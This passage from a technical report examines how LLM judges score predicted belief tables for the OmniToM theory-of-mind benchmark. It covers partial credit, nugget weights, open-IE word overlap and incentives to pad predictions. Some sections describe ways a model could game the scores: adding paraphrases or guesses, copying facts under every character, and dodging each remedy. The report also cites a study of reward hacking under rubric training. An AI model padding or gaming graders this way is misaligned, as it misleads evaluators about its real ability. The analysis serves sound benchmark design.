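Averaging the grades over many tables also hides how a model's errors are distributed. In Horn and Keuper's ranking, GPT-5 mini averaged 7.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.02. Claude often missed a table completely but extracted most of the others almost perfectly, while GPT-5 mini made partial errors throughout. Someone who can redo missing tables by hand would prefer Claude, because a missing table is easier to notice than a wrong number.

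A judge can also miss how serious an error is. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a document page and two extracted versions of it. The judge usually preferred a correct version to one with an error. When both had errors, 29% of the time it picked the version whose error the researchers had ranked as more serious. Their benchmark instead uses software to detect specific errors, and the total penalty for these errors caps the page's score, however good the rest is. A belief-table benchmark could do the same for errors about the one false belief that a story is meant to test.

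### From document tables to belief tables

None of these studies graded belief tables, where models' grades would probably agree less with people's. A belief table is partly an interpretation, whereas the content of a document table is printed on the page. Almost every predicted belief table would also fail Horn and Keuper's test of whether a reader could reconstruct the whole original, because even the best models leave out many gold rows. The grades might then bunch together at the low end.

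The errors also differ. A judge of extracted tables mostly has to notice that a value has changed or moved. In a belief table, nearly every row is reworded, and an important error may be a missing "Alice thinks" or the right sentence under the wrong actor. Judges' agreement with people varies even between kinds of document content. In an earlier study by Horn and Keuper, *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025), five judges graded extracted formulas from 0 to 10. Their scores had correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 with people's scores, and GPT-5, the judge in OmniToM, was at the top of that range.

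### When one grade is enough

One grade per table is enough to find outputs that have clearly failed and to rank systems that are far apart. It also suits tables with very different correct layouts, such as with rows and columns swapped, because row matching would need extra rules. It saves little money on belief tables, since OmniToM's row counts also take only one call per table.

Averaging over many tables reduces the random error in a ranking. Horn and Keuper ranked systems on 451 tables. If a judge's grades were off by about one point, at random and independently for each table, a system's average would be off by about 1/√451, or 0.05 points. That is small enough to separate Gemini 3 Pro, at 9.55, from LightOnOCR-2-1B, at 9.08, but not from Gemini 3 Flash, at 9.50. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, though, such as a preference for longer tables.

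## Credit for gold items that are only partly covered

Row matching keeps the detail that a single grade loses, but each match is usually still a yes or a no. If a gold row has two parts and the prediction contains only one, the judge must either credit the model for the part it left out or ignore the part it got right.

In the office example, Bawatneh and colleagues match two fragments to one gold row, the first about wanting a bigger office and the second about Xiao Li occupying it, and F1 is 0.91. If the second fragment were deleted and the judge still matched the first, precision would be 5/5, recall would be 5/6 and F1 would stay at 0.91, although the model would have dropped one of Xiao Hong's beliefs. If the judge didn't match the first fragment because it covers only half the row, precision would fall to 4/5, recall to 4/6 and F1 to 0.73.

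OmniToM's instructions support either score. The prompt specifies semantic equivalence, which favors the lower one, but the published example matches a fragment to a longer row, which favors the higher one.

### Right and wrong beliefs in one row

The same problem arises when a predicted row combines a correct belief with a wrong one. The judge prompt lets a compound row match two or three gold rows if each captures a distinct part of it, but has no instruction for a part that matches nothing. A row with two correct beliefs and one wrong one can therefore get a MatchCount of 2, with no penalty for the wrong belief.

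Take a gold table with ten rows and a model that also writes ten, six right and four wrong. Then merge each wrong row with a right one. The new table has six rows, four mixed and two entirely right, and contains exactly the same beliefs as before:

| Predicted table | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate rows | 6/10 | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Six rows, judge accepts mixed rows | 6/6 | 6/10 | 0.75 |
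| Six rows, judge rejects mixed rows | 2/6 | 2/10 | 0.25 |

A lenient judge gives this model perfect precision even though four of its ten beliefs are wrong, while a strict judge rejects four correct beliefs along with the wrong ones. Neither score describes the table as well as the original 0.60.

The MatchCounts don't show which of these happened. A row with a count of 1 may contain a single correct belief, or a correct belief and a wrong one. An easy way to test how GPT-5 treats the second kind of row would be to add a false belief to each predicted row it has already matched and grade the tables again. If the counts stay the same, GPT-5 is giving full credit to rows that are only partly correct.

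### One example under six rules

There are several ways to avoid rounding, and they can give very different scores. Here are two gold rows and two predicted rows, all for Bob and all made up for this comparison:

| Gold row | Predicted row |
|---|---|
| There is a box and a safe in the room | There is a box in the room |
| The object is in the box | The object is in the box and Alice has gone |

The first prediction leaves out the safe. The second adds a false belief, since Alice was still in the room when Bob left. In a worse version of the second prediction, "safe" replaces "box", so that Bob believes the object is in the safe and Alice has gone. Both halves of that row are wrong, and the model has failed the false-belief test. These are the F1 scores for the two versions:

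| Rule | Object in the box | Object in the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any right part makes a match | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Only complete matches count | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Split both tables into atomic rows | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One label per pair, with 0.5 for partial | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate labels for precision and recall | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Splitting the rows into propositions gives the most natural result, because each proposition counts once, however the model grouped them. Each table contains three propositions, two of which agree in the first version and one in the second. But the result depends on splitting the rows correctly, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier.

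Graded labels are simpler because the judge only needs a third option between yes and no. Hu and colleagues use such labels for court rulings, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. A weight of 0.5 is exactly right only when half of the row matches. If a gold row has four parts, the model gets 0.5 whether its prediction covers one part or three, instead of 0.25 or 0.75.

One label per pair also treats an omission and an error alike. Both pairs in the example are "partial", but the first prediction is entirely true and the second is half false. Under the fifth rule, the judge labels each pair separately for precision and recall. Precision is how much of the predicted row is right, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Recall is how much of the gold row the prediction covers, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Both measures average 0.75, and the separate labels show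 which predicted row is incomplete and which contains a mistake.

Some benchmarks measure only recall. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024) introduces a benchmark of database questions that models answer from long texts. GPT-4o-mini labels each gold row as an exact match, a partial match or no match, worth 100%, 50% or 0%, and the score is the average over the gold rows. A false belief attached to a right one would not necessarily lower this score. The labels agreed with human judgments 93.8% of the time on 20 questions, while a five-point scale had agreed poorly in a preliminary test. This slightly favors three grades over five, but 20 questions is a small sample. *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) uses the same scale and judge model.

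### Nuggets and their weights

Researchers in information retrieval have long graded answers against lists of facts, which they call nuggets. In the original method, from 2003, a nugget was a fact that an assessor could mark as either present or absent. Assessors also labelled each nugget "vital" if a good answer had to contain it, or "okay" if it was useful but not essential.

A recent version of the method, developed for a 2024 evaluation of systems that write answers from retrieved documents, adds a third label, so a nugget can have full, partial or no support in the answer. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) gives these labels scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. One of its measures also weights vital nuggets at 1 and okay nuggets at 0.5. Its strict measures treat partial support as no support.

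*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) has an example about African rulers' role in the slave trade. It lists five sample nuggets, four vital and one okay. GPT-4o, the judge, found full support in one answer for two of the vital nuggets, partial support for one and none for the last. The okay nugget also had partial support. Applying the published weights to these five gives:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
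|---|---|---|
| All nuggets | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 | 0.60 |
| All nuggets, strict | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| Vital nuggets | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 | 0.63 |
| Vital nuggets, strict | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by importance | (2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (4 + 0.5) | 0.61 |

The treatment of partial support matters more here than the importance weights. The main measure in both papers is the strict score for vital nuggets, and the 2025 paper omits the half-credit measures.

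Importance weights would suit belief tables. In a false-belief story, Bob's belief about where the object is could be labeled "vital", and his belief that there is a safe in the room could be labeled "okay". But importance is separate from coverage, so the judge would still need a rule for how much credit to give a vital row that is only half covered.

### Word-level credit in open information extraction

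Researchers in open information extraction dealt with partial matches long before language models were used as judges. Each extraction system determines where a statement begins and ends, so its output seldom matches a gold standard exactly.

*WiRe57* (Léchelle, Gotti and Langlais, 2018) tested seven systems on 57 sentences. Of the 1,355 statements the systems produced, 625 were paired with a gold statement, but only 62 matched it exactly. One reason is that an exact match had to include the words that annotators had to add to many gold statements. Even so, a scorer that accepted only exact matches would have been of little use.

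Their solution was to give credit for each shared word. A statement can match a gold statement only if the two share at least one word in the subject, the relation and the first object. For a predicted statement t and a gold statement g, the scores are then:

precision(t, g) = shared words / words in t

recall(t, g) = shared words / words in g

Words count as shared only if they appear in the same slot. The scorer pairs the statements one-to-one, starting with the highest-F1 pair, and adds up the shared words across pairs. Missing part of a gold statement therefore lowers recall in proportion to the words missed, and extra words lower precision.

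The second feature closed a loophole in OIE2016, an earlier benchmark. Léchelle and colleagues had written a 25-line program called Munchkin, which returned the whole sentence cut into slots at different places. OIE2016's scorer did not penalize overlong statements, and it ranked Munchkin well above real systems.

*WiRe57* pairs statements one-to-one, so a compound statement can get credit for only one of the gold statements it covers. CaRB fixed this in 2019 by letting one statement match several gold statements when calculating recall. For precision, it keeps one-to-one pairing, which *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (2022) describes as repeatedly choosing the most similar pair among the statements not yet matched.

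One-to-many matching also made it easier for long statements to score well. *CompactIE* (2022) describes a system that produces short statements. In one of the paper's examples, the system's output is more complete than both a rival's output and the gold standard, yet its CaRB F1 is 39.7 and the rival's is 62.0. The paper also points out that developers had tuned newer systems on CaRB scores, which pushed those systems toward the kind of output that scores well on CaRB. The example comes from the developers of the lower-scoring system, so it is not neutral evidence, but the benchmark *BenchIE* found the same tendency more widely.

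### When shared words express the wrong fact

*BenchIE* shows the problem with a sentence about a senator, Mitchell, who is sure of having "sufficient votes" to block a measure by means of "procedural actions". All four statements below begin with "Sen. Mitchell is confident he has", and only the last is correct:

| End of the statement | CaRB precision | CaRB recall | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|---|
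| sufficient | 1.00 | 0.44 | wrong |
| sufficient actions | 1.00 | 0.50 | wrong |
| sufficient procedural actions | 1.00 | 0.56 | wrong |
| sufficient votes | 1.00 | 0.50 | right |

Every word appears in the right slot of the gold statement, so precision is perfect throughout. The false claim that Mitchell has sufficient procedural actions gets more credit than the true claim that he has sufficient votes, only because it is one word longer.

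On average, CaRB's scores were higher than BenchIE's by 14 points for precision, 38 for recall and 26 for F1. These averages include the deliberately naive system that cuts each sentence at its verbs. Without it, the gaps for the six real systems are still large, at 13, 33 and 25 points based on the published figures.

The ranking changed too. Under CaRB, ROIE, a neural system, had a recall of 0.60 and Stanford's system had 0.29. Under BenchIE, ROIE had 0.09 and Stanford's system had 0.16. ROIE's statements averaged 16 words, while those from Stanford's system averaged about eight.

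Word-level credit would be just as misleading for belief tables, because it gives partial credit for matching words even when the content differs. In the comparison of six rules, changing the object's location from the box to the safe lowered the word-overlap score only from 0.79 to 0.73.

### A list of accepted wordings

BenchIE addresses this by listing the acceptable wordings of each fact and counting a statement as right only if it exactly matches one of them. For the Mitchell sentence, it lists 46 acceptable statements for four facts. The list includes "sufficient votes" without the rest of the phrase because the annotators decided that the shorter version still expresses the fact.

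This approach removes partial credit from the scoring, but the annotators still have to decide which words a statement can omit and remain complete. The two annotators, both experts working from written guidelines, agreed fairly well on which facts each sentence contained, with each annotator's statements covering 79% of the other's facts on average. Most of their disagreements were about which words were optional.

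The lists also took two annotators 80 hours each to write for 300 sentences. They produced 136,357 accepted statements for 1,350 facts, or about 100 per fact, while CaRB has 783 gold statements for the same sentences. At the same rate per fact, lists for OmniToM's 22,343 gold rows would take about 2,600 hours. Those lists would probably also have to be longer, because a model can express a belief in words that appear nowhere in the story, while extraction systems mostly reuse the words of the sentence.

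*BenchIE^FL* (2024) manually re-annotates BenchIE and keeps its fact-based approach. Although a 2023 comparison had rejected BenchIE, *BenchIE^FL* defends it as the best-designed benchmark in the field.

A language model judge can recognize paraphrases, so nobody needs to list the acceptable wordings. The idea of optional words is still useful, though, because the creators of a belief table could mark which parts of a gold row are essential. In "Xiao Hong needs the bigger office that Xiao Li occupies", they might decide that only "bigger" is optional. The judge could then answer yes or no and apply the same threshold to every model.

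### How the prompt sets the threshold

Without such marks, the threshold depends on the judge prompt. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about complaints, police reports and medical records. Some questions ask for a list of record numbers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, must accept or reject each answer and is instructed to "be lenient".

The prompt includes an example in which the right answer is records 283 and 285, and the model returns 1, 2 and 283. The prompt instructs the judge to say yes because the answer is partly correct, although the model found only one of the two right records and added two wrong ones. The example conflicts with the criterion it is meant to illustrate, which requires the answer to include most of the right records.

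Different rules give this answer very different scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole list must be correct | 0 |
| F1 over record numbers (precision 1/3, recall 1/2) | 0.40 |
| CIPHER's judge | 1 |

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues don't rely on the judge alone. Their main score for each question combines the judge's verdict, J, with the word overlap between the answer and the reference, L:

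score = 2 × L × J / (L + J)

J is 1 or 0, so an answer the judge rejects scores 0 and one it accepts scores 2L/(L + 1), which is higher than L unless the overlap is 0 or perfect. With an overlap of 0.40, the answer with two wrong records would get 0.57. The formula keeps an answer from getting full credit just because the judge is lenient, but it still gives this one more than its F1. The score also depends heavily on the judge's threshold, because a rejection would have lowered it from 0.57 to 0.

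Two researchers reviewed 750 of the judge's decisions and agreed with them very closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.91). But the paper describes the judge as withholding credit when quantities don't match, which is stricter than the prompt. The reviewers may have applied the prompt's more lenient rule themselves, or the sample may have contained few partly correct lists. Either way, the high agreement shows that the reviewers and the judge applied about the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is a good one for scoring lists.

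### How consistently judges use "partial"

A third label for partly covered items means judges don't have to force every borderline case into yes or no, but they have to draw two boundaries instead of one. The label is useful only if judges apply it consistently, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*The Great Nugget Recall* reports the largest comparison. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, labeled the same nuggets in the same answers as GPT-4o, without seeing its labels. The assessors had edited nuggets that GPT-4o drafted for 36 questions and had written their own for another 20.

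| Nuggets | Grader | None | Partial | Full | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | NIST assessors | 57.9% | 6.6% | 35.6% | 38.9 |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 54.1% | 18.7% | 27.2% | 36.6 |
| Handwritten | NIST assessors | 62.9% | 3.5% | 33.6% | 35.4 |
| Handwritten | GPT-4o | 57.8% | 17.6% | 24.6% | 33.4 |

GPT-4o used "partial" three to five times as often as the assessors did. Even if it had labeled every case the assessors called "partial" the same way, they would have disagreed with at least 65% of its "partial" labels for the edited nuggets and at least 80% for the handwritten ones.

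The last column, calculated here from the overall percentages, gives 0.5 for partial support. With this scoring, the totals for GPT-4o and the assessors differ by only about two points, compared with eight or nine under strict scoring, which uses the "full" column alone. Half credit reduces the effect of a judge assigning "partial" too often, because each disagreement with a neighboring label changes an item's score by only 0.5. This brings the average closer to the assessors' but doesn't make the individual labels more reliable.

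The prompt may be part of the cause, because it defines partial support only as a nugget that the answer partially captures, and gives no example. GPT-4o is also an old model. The comparison used only one assessor per question, so it doesn't show how often two people would disagree.

A newer judge did much better on a narrower task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether quotations supported medical claims, and two people labeled 70 of the same quotation-claim pairs. The judge had labeled 30 of these pairs partially supported; one annotator agreed on 26 of them and the other on 25. Across all 70 pairs, the annotators agreed with each other on 64, while one agreed with the judge on 64 and the other on 62.

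Whenever an annotator disagreed with the judge, the annotator's label was more generous. GPT-4o also tended to be stricter than people. A consistent bias is easier to correct than random disagreement. But the sample is small, and a single claim with a single quotation is easier to grade than one row among dozens.

Graders can disagree even when items are short. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) examines errors in bibliographic records, such as a wrong journal or a missing author. When simple rules couldn't settle a field, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged whether its value had "meaningful overlap" with the correct one. It marked values with overlap as partially correct, and classified the rest as either taken from a different paper or invented. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 80.4% of 521 fields, with a kappa of 0.67.

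"Meaningful overlap" leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. The paper treats "BMJ: British Medical Journal" as a partial match for "BMJ", but "Physical Review A" as wrong for "Physical Review Letters", although they share most of their words. A person who knows the journals would make the same distinction, but it doesn't follow from the phrase "meaningful overlap".

People can also find the middle label difficult. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) studies whether models abandon a position when a user challenges it. The judge labeled each response as holding firm, giving way partially or giving way completely, and most of its disagreements with people were close to the partial label. Even on the simpler question of whether the model gave way at all, two people who labeled the same 30 items agreed with a kappa of only 0.40, and the judge's agreement with each of them was about the same. In a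 case like this, a better judge can't help much until the labels are defined more clearly.

For belief tables, a clearer definition is available, because rows consist of propositions that the judge can count. The judge could report how many propositions a row contains and how many of them the other table supports. Precision and recall would then be:

precision = supported propositions in the predicted table / all propositions in the predicted table

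recall = supported propositions in the gold table / all propositions in the gold table

In the ten-belief case, precision is 6/10 whether the model writes ten rows or six. A repeated belief would still count each time, so this doesn't solve every problem with precision. Judges may also disagree about how many propositions a sentence contains, but listing them makes the disagreement visible. With a bare "partial", the reader knows only that something is missing or wrong.

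## Scoring long predictions without rewarding padding

A longer table has more chances to match gold rows, so a model can sometimes raise its score just by writing more. A fair score should remove this advantage without penalizing thorough answers. That is difficult because a row that matches nothing new in the gold table may still be correct.

### Three kinds of extra row

The office story about Xiao Hong and Xiao Li can illustrate all three, with made-up rows:

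| Kind of extra row | Example | Suitable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Xiao Hong: Xiao Hong has to talk Xiao Li into leaving the office | None, or a small charge for length |
| Unsupported claim | Xiao Hong: Xiao Li dislikes the bigger office | A full error in precision |
| Correct but unlisted | Xiao Li: Xiao Li occupies the bigger office | None |

The repetition is neither new nor false, though a small charge makes sense if somebody has to read the table.

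Unsupported claims should count as errors. Bawatneh and colleagues give an example from a story in which Jessica is holding a blue toy train and tells Manny, who is holding a red one, that she does not like hers. In Mistral-Small's table, Manny believes that Jessica doesn't know he dislikes the red train, but nothing in the story suggests that he dislikes it.

The unlisted row is correct, since Xiao Li surely knows which office he occupies, but the gold table has no rows for him. OmniToM is meant to collect the beliefs that matter to a story's social dynamics, but the prompt for the tested models doesn't mention relevance. It covers each actor's beliefs about the narrated events, including this one, so the model shouldn't be penalized for the row. The row shouldn't earn credit either, or a model could raise its score by listing obvious truths indefinitely.

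If the judge follows its instructions, all three rows get a MatchCount of 0. Adding four rows of any one kind to the office table lowers precision from 6/6 to 6/10 and F1 from 0.91 to 0.70. The score is therefore the same whether the model invented beliefs, repeated itself or noticed something the gold table lacks.

### What repetition costs

The penalty for repetition depends on how the judge matches paraphrases. If the judge instead matches all four paraphrases to the same gold row as the original, precision is 10/10, recall is still 5/6 and F1 stays at 0.91. Nothing in OmniToM's formula itself prevents this.

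In the office example, repetition gains nothing even with a careless judge, because precision is already perfect. A model that makes mistakes can gain. Suppose the gold table has ten rows and the model also writes ten, six right and four wrong, and then adds ten paraphrases of the right ones:

| Predicted table | F1 if paraphrases get no match | F1 if every paraphrase gets a match |
|---|---|---|
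| Office table | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Office table plus four paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Ten rows, six right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same ten rows plus ten paraphrases | 0.40 | 0.69 |

As the number of paraphrases grows, the four mistakes make up a smaller share of the predictions. Precision approaches 1 and F1 approaches 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, although the model has recovered nothing new.

Researchers could easily test whether GPT-5 rewards padding by adding four paraphrases to each of a hundred tables it has already graded, then having it grade them again. The human validation of the judge can't replace this test unless the tables used in it happened to contain many repetitions.

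### When a guess pays

Even a perfect judge can't stop a model from guessing. Suppose the matching is one-to-one, the gold table has m rows, the model has written n rows, and k of them have a match. Precision is k/n, recall is k/m, and so:

F1 = 2k / (m + n)

Now the model considers adding a row that has a probability p of matching a gold row without a partner. The expected score becomes:

expected F1 = 2(k + p) / (m + n + 1)

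The new score is higher than the old one if (k + p)(m + n) > k(m + n + 1). Subtracting k(m + n) from both sides leaves p(m + n) > k, or:

p > k / (m + n) = F1 / 2

An extra row therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching a new gold row is more than half the current F1. In the five-row prediction for Alice and Bob at the start of this report, four rows matched a gold table of eight, so F1 was 0.62 and the threshold was 0.31. Adding a guess with a 40% chance of matching would raise the expected F1 to 0.63, because F1 would rise to 0.71 if the guess succeeded and fall to 0.57 if it failed.

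Weaker models can raise their scores with guesses that are less likely to be correct. An added guess breaks even at about a 31% chance of being correct for Gemini-2.5 Pro, which scores 61.63, and at only 19% for Llama-3.1 8B, which scores 37.21. These thresholds are based on average scores, and the exact threshold varies because OmniToM computes F1 for each story separately.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the same rule for classifiers that sort items into two classes. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it should accept every item whose probability is above half the best achievable F1. They also showed that a classifier with no information does best by accepting everything.

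A belief table has no fixed list of candidates, but a model could come close to accepting everything by copying every narrated fact under every character. The gold table for Alice and Bob has seven rows for the world. Suppose a model copies all seven under Bob, and four of them match his gold rows. The same algebra applies to a batch of rows, so the copying raises F1 if the fraction that match is above half the current F1. Half of F1 is never more than 0.5, so 4/7 is always enough. The score rises even though the copying gives Bob the belief that Alice moved the object, which is the mistake the story is designed to test for.

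OmniToM's prompt doesn't include how the tables will be scored, so there is no reason to think the models adjusted the length of their tables to suit this rule. The rule becomes a problem once developers tune a prompt or train a model to raise the score.

### Scores that favor recall

F-beta is a version of F1 that can give more weight to recall or to precision. A β above 1 favors recall, and a β below 1 favors precision. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* writes it as a single fraction, which in terms of table rows is:

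F-beta = (1 + β²)k / (β²m + n)

Repeating the steps above gives the new break-even chance:

p > k / (β²m + n) = F-beta / (1 + β²)

With β = 1 this cutoff is half of F1, as before, and with β = 2 it is a fifth of the score. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that, when the true probabilities are known, no classifier gets a higher F-beta than the best rule that accepts everything above some probability.

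Take a gold table with 25 rows and a prediction with 20, of which 12 match. The model then adds 20 guesses, and three of them find a new match:

| Score | Before | Break-even chance | After 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Recall | 0.48 | 0 | 0.60 |

Only 15% of the guesses were right, yet the score with β = 2 went up. Under recall alone, any row with a chance of matching is worth adding. Recall-weighted scores suit tasks where a missing row is much worse than a wrong one, such as listing a patient's allergies for a doctor to check. They are a poor choice for a public ranking unless something else limits the length of predictions.

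### Long and short tables in OmniToM

OmniToM's tested models differ greatly in how much they write. Gemini-2.5 Flash wrote nearly twice as many rows as Gemini-2.5 Pro for the same stories:

| Model | Predicted rows | Rows with a match | Gold rows recovered, at most | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 24,258 | 55% | 60% | 55.75 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 12,681 | 80% | 49% | 61.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 8,785 | 86% | 38% | 53.53 |

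Flash's MatchCounts add up to 13,480 matched pairs and Pro's to 10,920. Every recovered gold row belongs to at least one pair, so these totals are upper limits on how many of the 22,343 gold rows each model recovered. The true figures are lower if several predicted rows match the same gold row. The limits also assume that the judge's two columns of counts agree.

Flash wrote 11,577 more rows than Pro but gained only 2,560 more pairs, or 22 per 100 extra rows. That is below Pro's break-even chance of about 30%, so adding rows at this rate would lower F1. The comparison is loose because Flash didn't simply extend Pro's tables. Under F-beta with β = 2, the extra rows would raise the score. If both models reached their limits, Flash would score 0.59 and Pro 0.53, with all stories pooled.

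Bawatneh and colleagues conclude from their audit that models that write more tend to recover more gold rows, but that volume alone doesn't explain the scores. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, wrote the second-longest tables, but only 36% of its rows matched gold rows, and it recovered at most 36% of the gold rows. Mistral-Large, by contrast, wrote few wrong rows but too few rows overall.

Some of the gap between the two Gemini models is unrelated to padding. Flash's output was unusable for 4.7% of the stories, compared with 0.1% for Pro. If those stories counted as zero, Flash's average on the rest would be about 58.5, still three points behind Pro.

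The larger uncertainty is what Flash's 10,934 unmatched rows contain. Bawatneh and colleagues say they may be unsupported or redundant, but some are probably correct rows missing from the gold tables, especially since scores rose when the team used a different model's gold tables. If a third of each model's unmatched rows were harmless, either repetitions or correct beliefs, and the precision formula ignored them, the two models would be about level at an F1 of 0.62, assuming recall at its upper limit for both. If half were harmless, Flash would lead 0.65 to 0.63. Reading a few hundred unmatched rows from each model would show whether Pro's advantage comes from understanding the stories better or from stopping sooner.

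### Correct claims that the reference lacks

Image captions raise the same problem, since a reference caption never mentions everything in a picture. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by the company DatologyAI, used two methods to measure the precision of captions from 14 models on 4,870 images. Both methods compared each caption with three reference captions.

The first measure was the share of a caption's distinct content words that also appeared in the references. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split the caption into separate factual claims and labeled each one supported, unsupported or unverifiable. Precision was then:

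precision = supported claims / (supported claims + unsupported claims)

The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Qwen3.5-4B came last by word overlap, with a precision of 0.31, and first under the judge, with 0.88. Its captions averaged 5,229 characters and often included notes on how it was doing the task. Words such as "identify" and "analysis" rarely appear in reference captions, so word overlap counted them as errors, while the judge ignored them because they aren't claims about the image. InternVL3.5-4B's captions were a seventh as long but contained 13 claims on average, compared with 18 for Qwen.

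For belief tables, the most useful part of this design is the third label, "unverifiable". It applies when the references don't address a claim's subject, such as the mood of a scene, and the claim then counts neither for nor against the model. But some correct details can still be penalized, because the judge must mark an object as unsupported if no reference mentions it and it should reasonably be visible. In one example, the judge counts a wooden beam in a caption as an error because the references don't mention it. The judge never sees the image, so it can't check whether the beam is there.

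The study's developers checked 200 of the judge's decisions against the images before running the rest, and found few problems. This is some evidence that the judge is accurate on average, but a model that correctly describes details missing from the references will still get a lower precision score.

A judge can check predictions in belief tables more easily, because the story is short and already in the prompt. The prompt could also instruct GPT-5 to decide whether the story supports each unmatched row.

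The unit of length also matters. DatologyAI trained two models that differed only in their training data. One wrote captions averaging 993 characters, and the other averaged 2,449. The shorter captions had fewer unsupported claims, 1.98 per caption instead of 2.45. DatologyAI attributes this to brevity and describes the two models' accuracy per character as similar, but its figures show that the shorter captions had about twice as many unsupported claims per 1,000 characters. Per claim, the shorter captions were slightly more accurate, with a precision of 0.833 against 0.815. Counting errors per character makes a model look more accurate if it pads its output with text that makes no claims, so errors per claim are the better measure.

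### Prompts that allow extra answers

Some judge prompts explicitly allow a response to contain more than the reference. The prompt in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* requires a response to contain at least as much information as the reference, but allows it to be more specific, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", or to include "additional possible correct answers".

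This is a sensible way to avoid punishing detail, but the prompt also tells the judge that it doesn't need to assess whether the response is correct. An uncertain model could therefore list several answers, and the judge might accept the set because one of them matches. The paper acknowledges that it didn't study vague or multiple answers. Its comparison with human graders can't show whether this is a problem either, because their guidelines also told them, in strict cases, to accept a response that contained everything in the reference.

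The rule would give full credit to a belief-table row such as "The object is in the box, and Bob knows that Alice moved it." It would do more damage here than on a single question, because a model could add extra content to every row. A safer rule would let the extra content pass the matching step but count it as a separate claim.

### Length and rubric scores

Most evidence on whether longer answers score higher comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. A criterion that requires a specific fact works much like a gold row, so a rubric of such criteria mainly measures recall.

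*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen, and both models' scores rose too. The instruction also changed what the answers said, so the gain may come from useful content rather than length.

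Training can also push a model toward longer responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as a model trained on rubric scores. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required including something, but length had almost no relation to meeting the criteria that required leaving something out. The paper doesn't claim that the rubric caused the growth, though one would expect this pattern from a score that mostly rewards recall.

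Other studies find a weaker connection between length and score. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared long reports written by AI research agents and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 for the Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which it attributes partly to longer reports covering more of the criteria. *NoeVera* (2026) used regression to estimate what each system would score at a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and left the ranking unchanged.

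A correlation between length and score can easily be mistaken for a preference for long answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 exam questions and graded one another's answers. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the configurations that wrote more overall had no advantage over the others. The judges had a scoring standard for most questions, often including the official answer, and none of the configurations was trying to pad its answers.

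These results suggest that a judge with a reference is unlikely to reward length itself. The risk for belief tables comes from how the score is calculated, because more rows do cover more of the gold table. This risk is greatest when someone optimizes for the score.

### Remedies and how to get around them

Evaluators have several ways to discourage padding, each with its own loophole:

| Remedy | What it limits | How a model can get around it |
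|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates first | Repetitions | Add a trivial new detail to each copy |
| Cap the number of rows | All rows beyond the cap | Put several claims in one row |
| Set a length allowance | Long rows and long tables | Pad up to the allowance |
| Compute F1 at K | Everything after the first K rows | Put the safest rows first |
| Check extra rows against the source | Unsupported claims | Add obvious truths, if they earn credit |

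If duplicates are removed before matching, the office example scores 0.91 with or without the four paraphrases, even if the judge would have matched them all. This step may also remove different beliefs that have nearly the same wording, so it should compare rows only within one actor and keep any row that isn't clearly a duplicate.

A cap on prediction length has to vary with the story. OmniToM's gold tables average 12 rows for stories about persuasion and 47 for ambiguous ones, so a fixed cap of 25 would do nothing for the first group and make a full answer impossible for the second. A cap of, say, one and a half times the number of gold rows would work better. It should count propositions rather than rows, because otherwise a model could pack several guesses into one row. However, telling the model the cap reveals roughly how many rows to write.

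F1 at K scores only the first K rows, which works for ranked lists. But OmniToM prompts models to list narrated facts first, and each gold table has about eight of them. With K = 10, the score would therefore depend mostly on facts that models already extract well, and hardly at all on what the characters believe. For F1 at K to work here, the prompt would have to request rows in order of confidence or importance.

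### Length allowances

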